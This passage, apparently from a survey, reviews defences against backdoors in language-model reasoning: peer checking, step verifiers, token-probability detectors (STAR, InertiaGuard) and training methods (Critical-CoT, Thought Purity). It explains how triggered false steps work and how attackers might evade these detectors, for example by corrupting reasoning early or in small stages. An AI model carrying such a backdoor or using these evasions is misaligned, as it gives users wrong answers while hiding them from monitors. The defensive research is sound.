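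Park and colleagues got better results on arithmetic when they changed the defence so that the model gave a confidence score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. For BadChain with the symbol trigger, the table shows how often a randomly chosen triggered solution would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Benchmark | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
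|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 98% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| ASDiv | 98% | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| CSQA | 89% | 91% | 97% | 100% |
| StrategyQA | 82% | 83% | 95% | 97% |
| Letter | 91% | 71% | 56% | 54% |

On the two arithmetic benchmarks, the check separated triggered from clean solutions almost perfectly, although Park and colleagues argue that plausible false steps compromise it. The check may have worked well on these benchmarks because a model asked to score a solution will mark down a strange multiplication, even one that agrees with the answer. BadChain's false step also tends to repeat the trigger, which gives the checker another cue.

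Larger models did better on the commonsense questions but worse on Letter, where the false step reverses the answer. It could be easier to mistake a reversal for part of a word puzzle than to mistake a multiplication by 2.1 for part of a problem about trees. That may explain the low scores on Letter, but not why smaller models did better there. A second attack, which puts the rule in the standing instructions, also scored worst on Letter, between 49% and 66%.

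Park and colleagues also report that the check caught every BadChain attack on Letter with the 70-billion-parameter model at a false-alarm rate of 5%. This can't be right, because the score in the table would then be at least 95%, and it is 54%. Perhaps the model gave nearly every solution the same confidence score, so any cut-off would flag almost all of them or almost none.

### Agents that check one another

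A compromised model may be a poor judge of its own reasoning, so *PeerGuard* (Fan and Li, 2025) has agents check one another. In the basic version, two agents answer the same question using a reasoning template like the one in Chain-of-Scrutiny. Each then reads the other's response, states whether it agrees, and looks for inconsistencies between the reasoning and the answer.

Fan and Li tested this defence on GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, using the same kind of rule that makes a model choose option C. Without the defence, triggered agents gave a wrong answer 92% to 99% of the time. With the defence, two poisoned agents detected 77% to 96% of triggered responses. When a simple instruction to think step by step replaced the template, they detected 40% to 77%.

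Poisoned agents can catch each other, probably because the attacker's rule covers how to answer a multiple-choice question but not how to review someone else's answer. An agent can therefore choose option C itself and still notice that its partner's reasoning points to D. Fan and Li assume that compromising an agent does not impair its ability to check others, but that holds only when the attacker's rule does not cover reviewing. An attacker who expected the defence could add an instruction to approve any response to a triggered question.

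Agents that share a BadChain prompt would probably fail to detect the attack even without that instruction. They would have seen the same demonstrations, in which a multiplication follows the trigger, so both would probably reach 12.6. Each would then find that the other's answer matched its own and that the trace supported it. Self-consistency fails against BadChain for the same reason, and PeerGuard's poor results against AKRASIA fit this explanation.

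A checker with a different model and a clean prompt would avoid the shared fault, but it would still accept 12.6 if it checked only for consistency. Consistency checks have the same limitation when applied to agents that use tools. Hu and colleagues' ReAgent defence compares an agent's stated thought with its action. It also reconstructs the user's instruction from the agent's thoughts, which could reveal that the agent had reasoned its way to a different task.

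### Judging each step

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, train a separate model to check validity. The group includes Guo and Tourani, who devised DarkMind. Their verifier runs on the user's own hardware and treats the main model as untrusted. It labels a step as supported if the step follows from the question and the steps before it:

z_t is supported if it follows from x, z₁, …, z_{t−1}

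Here x is the question and z_t is step t. The first unsupported step is the "point of fracture". In the tree problem, the labels would be:

- 21 − 15 = 6: supported by the question
- 6 × 2.1 = 12.6: unsupported, so this is the point of fracture
- The answer is 12.6: supported by the step above

A consistency check covers only the last of these links. The verifier has to check all of them, which is harder than the definition suggests. If the definition is read literally, 6 × 2.1 = 12.6 follows from anything, because the arithmetic is correct. The error is treating the result as the number of trees. Guo and colleagues address this by also counting an "arbitrary heuristic" as unsupported, but the verifier must then identify what is arbitrary in each kind of problem.

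Many good steps also rely on facts that the question doesn't give. A history solution may need Napoleon's date of birth, and the verifier can approve that step only if it already has the correct date. In the ticket example, it would have to classify a 5% booking fee as either ordinary background knowledge or an invention.

A verifier trained on labelled traces may also learn to associate certain phrases or positions with attacks instead of judging the logic. False steps that break the problem's rules tend to come late in a trace, while traces that justify a chosen answer often go wrong at the start. Guo and colleagues therefore balance where the errors appear in their training data, then use reinforcement learning to penalise reliance on surface patterns.

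Guo and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 verifier reached an average F1 score of 93.5% across three families of attack and outperformed a 20-billion-parameter model that had not had the same training. If the test set had equal numbers of attacked and clean traces, and the verifier missed as many attacks as it raised false alarms, it would have missed 6.5% of attacks and wrongly flagged 6.5% of clean traces. Guo and colleagues also report that training on a restricted family of attacks helped the verifier detect others.

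These results come from the verifier's own developers, and real traces may be harder to judge. For example, DeepSeek-R1 wrongly flagged many clean training examples when researchers had it look for logical faults.

### Solving the problem again

A defender can also ignore the trace and have an independent, clean model solve the same problem. If the clean model answers 6 and the original model answered 12.6, the defender should investigate the difference.

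The second model needs a clean prompt as well as clean weights. BadChain works on untampered models, so forwarding the whole prompt would pass on the attack. The defender should send only the question. A trigger in the question should then be harmless, because the second model has not learned to respond to it.

Models without backdoors also disagree sometimes. If two such models each solve 90% of problems and their mistakes are independent, at least one will be wrong on 19% of problems, and they will disagree on most of those. Comparing answers therefore works best on problems that both models nearly always solve.

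The table compares the three kinds of check. Entries marked "inferred" rest on reasoning, not on an experiment.

| Outcome | Consistency check | Validity check | Re-solving by a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted trace, wrong answer | Should miss it, but scrutiny prompts catch some cases, partly through mentions of the trigger (tested) | Can find the false step (tested) | Catches it if the clean model sees only the question (inferred) |
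| Corrupted trace, right answer | Misses it if the later steps still lead to the right answer (inferred) | Can find the false step, with many false alarms (tested on training examples only) | Misses it, because the answers match (inferred) |
| Sound trace, wrong answer | Catches most cases (tested on attacks that force a fixed option) | Catches it if the answer counts as a step, as in TraceGuard (tested) | Catches it (inferred) |
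| Missing trace | Has nothing to compare unless the model writes a new trace (inferred) | Has no steps to judge (inferred) | Catches wrong answers only (inferred) |
| Overlong trace | Misses it (inferred) | Could flag unneeded steps, but TraceGuard excludes this attack (inferred) | Misses it unless someone also compares lengths (inferred) |

Re-solving problems with a clean model makes more sense as a spot check on a cheaper or faster model than as a check on every answer, even though it may look like the best choice in the rows for wrong answers. A user who has a clean model that can solve the same problems might as well use it for everything. Suppose a service answers 100,000 questions and 100 of them contain a trigger. Re-solving a random 1% of the questions would have about a 63% chance of including at least one triggered case. Someone would still have to tell that case apart from the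 ordinary disagreements in the sample.

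## Detection from token probabilities, and training models to question their steps

A defender who runs the model can examine the probability it gives each token in a trace, as well as the text. A false step that reads smoothly may still leave an unusual pattern in these probabilities. The detectors STAR (Park and colleagues, January 2026) and InertiaGuard (Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) look for such patterns without changing the model. Other defences retrain the model to reject false steps itself.

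### The same trace with and without its prompt

STAR stands for state-transition amplification ratio. For each token in a finished trace, it compares two probabilities from the same model. Q_t is the probability of token t given the whole prompt and the trace so far. P_t is its probability given only the trace so far, with the prompt removed. The ratio is

Λ_t = Q_t / (P_t + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A high ratio means that the model wrote the token because of something in the prompt. In BadChain's problem about trees, nothing in 21 − 15 = 6 suggests multiplying by 2.1, so the model would be unlikely to write that step without the poisoned demonstrations.

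Honest solutions also depend on the prompt, since nobody could guess the number of trees without reading the question. A single high ratio is therefore weak evidence, and STAR looks for a run of them. It takes the logarithm of each ratio, s_t, and keeps a running total:

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + s_t − k)

Ordinary tokens have an s_t below k, so they lower the total towards zero. Park and colleagues set k to 2, start counting at the tenth token, and raise an alarm if the total exceeds 8.5. The following example uses invented numbers and treats 2.1 as one token.

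| Token | Q (with prompt) | P (without prompt) | s | Running total g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, the correct result | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 6, starting the extra step | 0.90 | 0.01 | 4.50 | 2.50 |
| × | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.94 | 3.44 |
| 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.0005 | 7.50 | 8.94 (alarm) |
| = | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 6.96 |

The late start matters because the first words of any solution are hard to predict without the question. When Park and colleagues counted from the beginning on the letter-joining task, the share of attacks STAR caught on Llama 3 8B fell from 100% to 8%.

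### How often STAR catches BadChain

The table shows the share of symbol-trigger BadChain attacks that STAR detected at a threshold that also flagged 5% of clean traces.

| Benchmark | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Ministral 8B | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 100% | 100% | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| ASDiv | 100% | 100% | 16% | 98% | 100% |
| CSQA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
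| StrategyQA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Letter | 100% | 100% | 80% | 66% | 41% |

Park and colleagues describe the performance as consistently near-perfect, which is true of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. But STAR missed about four in five arithmetic attacks on Ministral, a model of the same size that appears only in an appendix. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the published ranking scores are nearly 100% on Letter and only 83% on StrategyQA. Those two scores are incompatible with the detection rates in the table, but they would fit if swapped.

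STAR might be detecting BadChain's repeated trigger phrase more than the false step, because a single token can be enough for STAR to flag a response if the prompt makes that token about 36,000 times as likely. In one example, STAR's running total started to rise at the phrase and peaked at the multiplication. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that STAR can detect faulty logic without relying on the trigger, but a running total would peak late in either case.

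Their second type of attack, which puts a rule in the standing instructions, is a better test because on arithmetic the rule does not tell the model to repeat the trigger. STAR still caught at least 99% of these attacks on Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, so the multiplication alone is probably enough on those two models. On Llama 3.3 70B, STAR caught 82% on GSM8K and 53% on ASDiv, while the modified version of Chain-of-Scrutiny caught all of them.

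All these figures depend on a well-chosen alarm level. At the preset level of 8.5, more than half of STAR's alarms for the rule-based attack on Qwen3 8B and GSM8K would have been false, even if it caught every attack. Park and colleagues reply that a defender can adjust the level, but that requires clean traces, which they assume the defender doesn't have.

STAR needs little extra computation. The model has already computed Q while writing the trace, and one more pass over the finished text gives P for every token. This took less than half a second per question on every model in the timing comparison. The headline 42-fold speedup is relative to ONION, which has to rescore the text for each word. STAR was about 5.5 times as fast as Chain-of-Scrutiny on Llama 3 8B.

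### An attacker who starts early

An attacker who knew about the late start could put the corruption at the beginning of the solution. This usually made BadChain less successful. Park and colleagues conclude that an attacker must choose between evading STAR and changing the answer.

StrategyQA is an exception. On Llama 3.3 70B, the early version still succeeded 60% of the time, and STAR caught fewer than 1% of those attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. On Qwen3 32B, the early version succeeded 99.8% of the time, and STAR caught 25%. Ordinary mistakes may account for some of the successes on Llama, but they don't explain the 99.8% success rate on Qwen.

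Less conspicuous steps might also evade detection. All the planted steps in these tests were operations that a model would hardly ever produce on its own, such as reversing a finished answer. Adding a booking fee to a ticket order is much more ordinary, so P would be higher and the ratio lower.

Park and colleagues did not test backdoors in a model's weights, though they expect STAR to work on them. That seems plausible if the trigger is in the question, because removing the prompt also removes the trigger. If the trigger appears in the trace and the rule is in the weights, both remain when STAR computes P. The false step would then be likely with or without the prompt, so the ratio would stay low.

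### What the model would answer at each point

InertiaGuard detects backdoors in the weights of image models, including ReShift, a backdoor that makes the model reconsider a correct answer and reason its way to a wrong one. At the end of each sentence, the detector cuts off the trace, adds a cue for the final answer, and records the probability of each option. These probabilities show what the model would have answered at each point.

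For any two points i and j, it calculates how far this belief moved:

B = Σ p_j(o) × log[ p_j(o) / p_i(o) ], summed over the options o

It also adds up the entropy, H, of all the tokens in between. Entropy measures how uncertain the model was about its next token, and it is zero if only one continuation was possible. Belief inertia is the difference:

BI = H − B

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model choosing between two descriptions of a pool gives "dirty" a probability of 1% before it reconsiders and 99% afterwards. The change in belief, B, is about 4.5. If the model wrote 20 tokens in between and most were uncertain, with an average entropy of 0.6, then H is 12 and belief inertia is 7.5. If those tokens were instead a memorised reversal with an average entropy of 0.05, H is 1 and belief inertia is −3.5.

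There is a reason to expect honest reasoning to have the higher value. Suppose a model is 90% likely to write a passage that will leave it 99% sure of "dirty". If its beliefs were consistent over time, it should already give "dirty" a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89%. In general, if q is the probability of the passage,

p_before ≥ q × p_after

If the model was almost certain to write a passage, that passage therefore can't much change the probability it gives to an answer, because that probability should already account for the passage's conclusion. A genuine correction can change the probability because the model was uncertain what it would write next.

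A backdoored model can break this rule. Its training teaches it to write the planted turn when the trigger is present, but not necessarily to give the attacker's answer if interrupted before that turn. Its most likely answer can then change suddenly within a few predictable sentences.

The proof assumes that the model has consistent beliefs, which real models may not have, and that it always picks its most likely next token. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare each trace with clean ones instead of treating every negative value as an attack. They also check only passages containing at least one word that depends on the image, and they find these words by replacing the image with a black frame. Without this filter, routine arithmetic could raise false alarms, because it is predictable and can also determine the answer. A trace's score is the lowest belief inertia among the passages checked.

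### Hijacks caught and false alarms

To set the alarm threshold, a defender runs the model on 50 clean examples of the task and picks the level that 5% of them would exceed. The defender does not need to know the trigger. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with four backdoors: two versions of ReShift, plus BadToken and ReWire, which override or explain away the correct answer. The table shows the average share of successful attacks caught by each method and by models that only read the trace.

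| Benchmark | Monitor with text only | Monitor with text and image | InertiaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 60% | 95% | 99% |
| ScienceQA | 53% | 86% | 96% |
| MathVista | 7% | 27% | 91% |
| MMMU | 13% | 44% | 89% |

The advantage is largest on the two harder benchmarks, probably because InertiaGuard only has to detect that the model changed its conclusion too easily, which it can do without the right answer. It also worked on other models, with detection rates of 91% to 100% on A-OKVQA. On questions without answer options, detection was less reliable at low false-alarm rates.

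The false-alarm rate is less certain than it appears in the table. Zhang and colleagues aimed for 5% and report that the actual rate stayed near that target when they varied how randomly the model chose its words, but they give no figures. With 50 clean examples, the threshold for raising an alarm depends on the two or three most suspicious ones. By a rough calculation, a defender who set the threshold once could end up with an actual rate between about 2% and 12%.

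The entropy part of the score also contributes less than one might expect from the theory. A version that measured only how far belief moved still caught 93% of attacks on the two easier benchmarks and 75% on the harder ones, compared with 97% and 90% for the full method. Removing the belief measure and keeping entropy lowered the rates much more, to 41% and 19%.

Zhang and colleagues also designed five attacks against their detector. In the most effective one, the model shifted its answer in six small stages instead of all at once. The attack succeeded on 80% of triggered questions, and InertiaGuard caught 78% of those successes, so about 17% of triggered questions ended in an undetected wrong answer. Another attack removed the sudden jump by training the model to favour the attacker's answer from the start, and InertiaGuard caught 87% of its successes. An attacker could combine the two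 methods, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that.

The detector added 0.81 seconds to an average response time of 4.91 seconds and needed no extra graphics cards. The monitor with access to the image took only 0.14 seconds, but it is a second large model and occupied four more cards.

### Teaching a model to refuse the false step

Truong and Le's Critical-CoT instead trains the model to find suspicious steps while it answers. They poison ordinary reasoning problems, then have a clean Qwen3 model answer them with an instruction to look for a trigger and an unjustified step. The model identifies the suspicious part, writes that it will ignore it, and solves the problem normally. Truong and Le then delete the instruction and keep the poisoned problems and the responses as training data. Some of the poisoned problems have poisoned demonstrations, as in BadChain, and others have only a trigger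 in the question, as with a backdoor in the weights. Half the training data is clean.

The model first learns to imitate the cautious responses, then trains on pairs of responses to learn which to prefer. For a poisoned problem, it should prefer the cautious response to the corrupted one, and for a clean problem, it should prefer a normal solution to one that warns of an attack that isn't there. On GSM8K, the first stage alone made GPT-OSS-20B raise false alarms on 13.4% of clean questions and lowered its accuracy on them to 76.5%. Adding the second stage cut the false-alarm rate to 1.0% and raised accuracy to 91.7%.

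The second stage may be enough by itself. A model trained only on preferences identified the false step in only 24% of attacks, but it answered 91.7% of triggered questions correctly, compared with 92.2% after both stages. It seems to have learned to ignore the attack without mentioning it, which is a more accurate description than Truong and Le's claim that it lacks defensive knowledge. This is good enough for a user who wants the right answer, but less useful to someone who wants to know about the attack.

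The next table gives accuracy on GSM8K. The last two columns show how often the trained models answered triggered questions correctly. Without the defence, the models answered fewer than 10% of these questions correctly.

| Model | Clean questions, before training | Clean questions, after training | Triggered, BadChain | Triggered, fine-tuned backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.9% | 91.7% | 92.2% | 72.4% |
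| Llama 2 13B | 43.4% | 42.2% | 41.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5% | 96.8% | 95.9% | 91.7% |

The planted step appeared in fewer than 1% of triggered answers for every model and benchmark. GPT-OSS was less accurate with the fine-tuned backdoor mostly because the attacker's training had already damaged the model, and the defence did not repair that damage.

### Triggers and tasks outside the training data

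The defence would be of little use if it worked only on the roughly 50 triggers in its training data. Truong and Le write that they tested it on two unseen triggers, but they also list both as examples from the training set, so one of these statements must be wrong. In another test, the model identified an everyday phrase that asks for an opinion as the trigger 97.5% of the time, but it is unclear whether that phrase was in the training set.

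The evidence on unseen tasks is better. Truong and Le trained models on arithmetic, where the false step multiplies the answer, and tested them on multiple-choice questions, where it shifts the answer to the next letter. They also did the reverse. The models identified the false step in 90% to 97% of cases, so they had learned more than to flag an extra multiplication. These tests used poisoned demonstrations, so they don't show whether the defence against fine-tuned backdoors transfers as well.

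In all these tests, the attack adds one odd operation to the end of a correct solution. If the trigger were a topic, there would be no odd phrase for the model to detect, and Truong and Le acknowledge that they did not study such triggers. An attack like DarkMind's, which changes a number halfway through the solution, would leave no separate step to reject. Critical-CoT also did poorly in an outside test against the Cancerous Backdoor, whose triggers are harmless remarks.

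Truong and Le argue that mistaking a harmless phrase for a trigger does no damage, because the phrase has no effect on the answer. That is true of "in your opinion", but a model that wrongly dismissed an unusual condition in a contract or an order would get the answer wrong. False alarms occur on about 1% of clean questions, so such errors should be uncommon.

### A weaker result from reinforcement learning

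In *Thought Purity* (2025), Xue, Bi and colleagues had tried a similar idea with reinforcement learning. Their model receives one reward for a correct answer and another for starting a suspicious trace with a warning label and marking off the harmful steps. They tested it on BadChain prompts with 8-billion-parameter models.

Most of the reductions in attack success are small, although the abstract says the method "significantly reduces" it. On GSM8K, the share of triggered questions that ended in the attacker's answer fell from 22.2% to 20.2% for a DeepSeek model and from 55.3% to 52.3% for Qwen3. Across four benchmarks, seven of the eight results for these two models fell by 1 to 5 percentage points, and the eighth fell by 8 points, from about 30 of 150 questions to 18. The reductions were somewhat larger for an ordinary Llama model, up to 12 points on StrategyQA.

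The training raised Qwen3's accuracy on triggered GSM8K questions only from 21.8% to 24.5%. Its accuracy on clean questions was 85.8%, so the training recovered about 4% of the accuracy lost to the attack. Still, the reward for labels seems to have helped, because when Xue and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the attacker's answer became more common in five of the eight tests.

They also report that training was unstable and that the ideal response, a warning followed by a clean solution, was rare. That may explain much of the gap between this method and Critical-CoT. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already shows sometimes, so it has little to strengthen when the model almost never warns about its prompt. Critical-CoT supplies hundreds of written examples of that behaviour, and Xue and colleagues suggest starting with such examples for small models. The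 two papers used different models and settings, so their numbers don't measure the gap exactly.

### What each defence requires

| Defence | Access to the model | Data | Assumptions about the attack | Tested against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | Token probabilities, with and without the prompt | Clean traces, if the defender wants a chosen false-alarm rate | The false step is unlikely without the prompt | Attacks through the prompt |
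| InertiaGuard | Token probabilities, and the ability to interrupt traces and replace images | 50 clean examples per task | A sudden change of answer that depends on the image | Backdoors in the weights of image models |
| Critical-CoT | Weights, for training | About 1,000 examples, half of them clean, and a clean model to write responses | An odd phrase and an added step | Attacks through the prompt and backdoors in the weights |
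| Thought Purity | Weights, for training | Questions with known answers, some of them poisoned | Poisoned demonstrations like BadChain's | Attacks through the prompt |

None of the four methods requires knowing the exact trigger, but each was designed for a certain kind of attack. Both companies that run open-weight models and providers of closed models could use any of them, and the providers could also calibrate them on traffic from many customers.

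A customer of that provider has far fewer options. Critical-CoT and Thought Purity need the weights, and InertiaGuard needs a service that can restart the model in the middle of a trace. Park and colleagues suggest that customers might run STAR where a service reveals the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Those probabilities would usually be enough for Q, but often not for P. STAR works because the planted token is unlikely without the prompt, so it would often be missing from the list, and the customer would learn only that its probability was below the lowest one shown.

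The customer is left with defenses that add text to the prompt. Truong and Le describe a version of Critical-CoT that needs no training and instead adds its warnings and some worked examples to the prompt. Xue and colleagues also found that a warning in the prompt reduced BadChain's success on GSM8K, though they give no figure. But warnings make every request longer, and an attacker who intercepts the prompt can delete them. They also led one model to mistake "For Christmas" for a trigger in a harmless question about toys. A model with a backdoor in its weights still multiplied its answer by 2.1 when given the warnings.

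The step verifier that Guo and colleagues trained is probably a better choice for this customer, because it is separate from the main model, and an attacker who controls the prompt or the main model does not automatically control it. But the verifier needs the full trace, so it would have little to check if a service showed only a summary of the model's reasoning.
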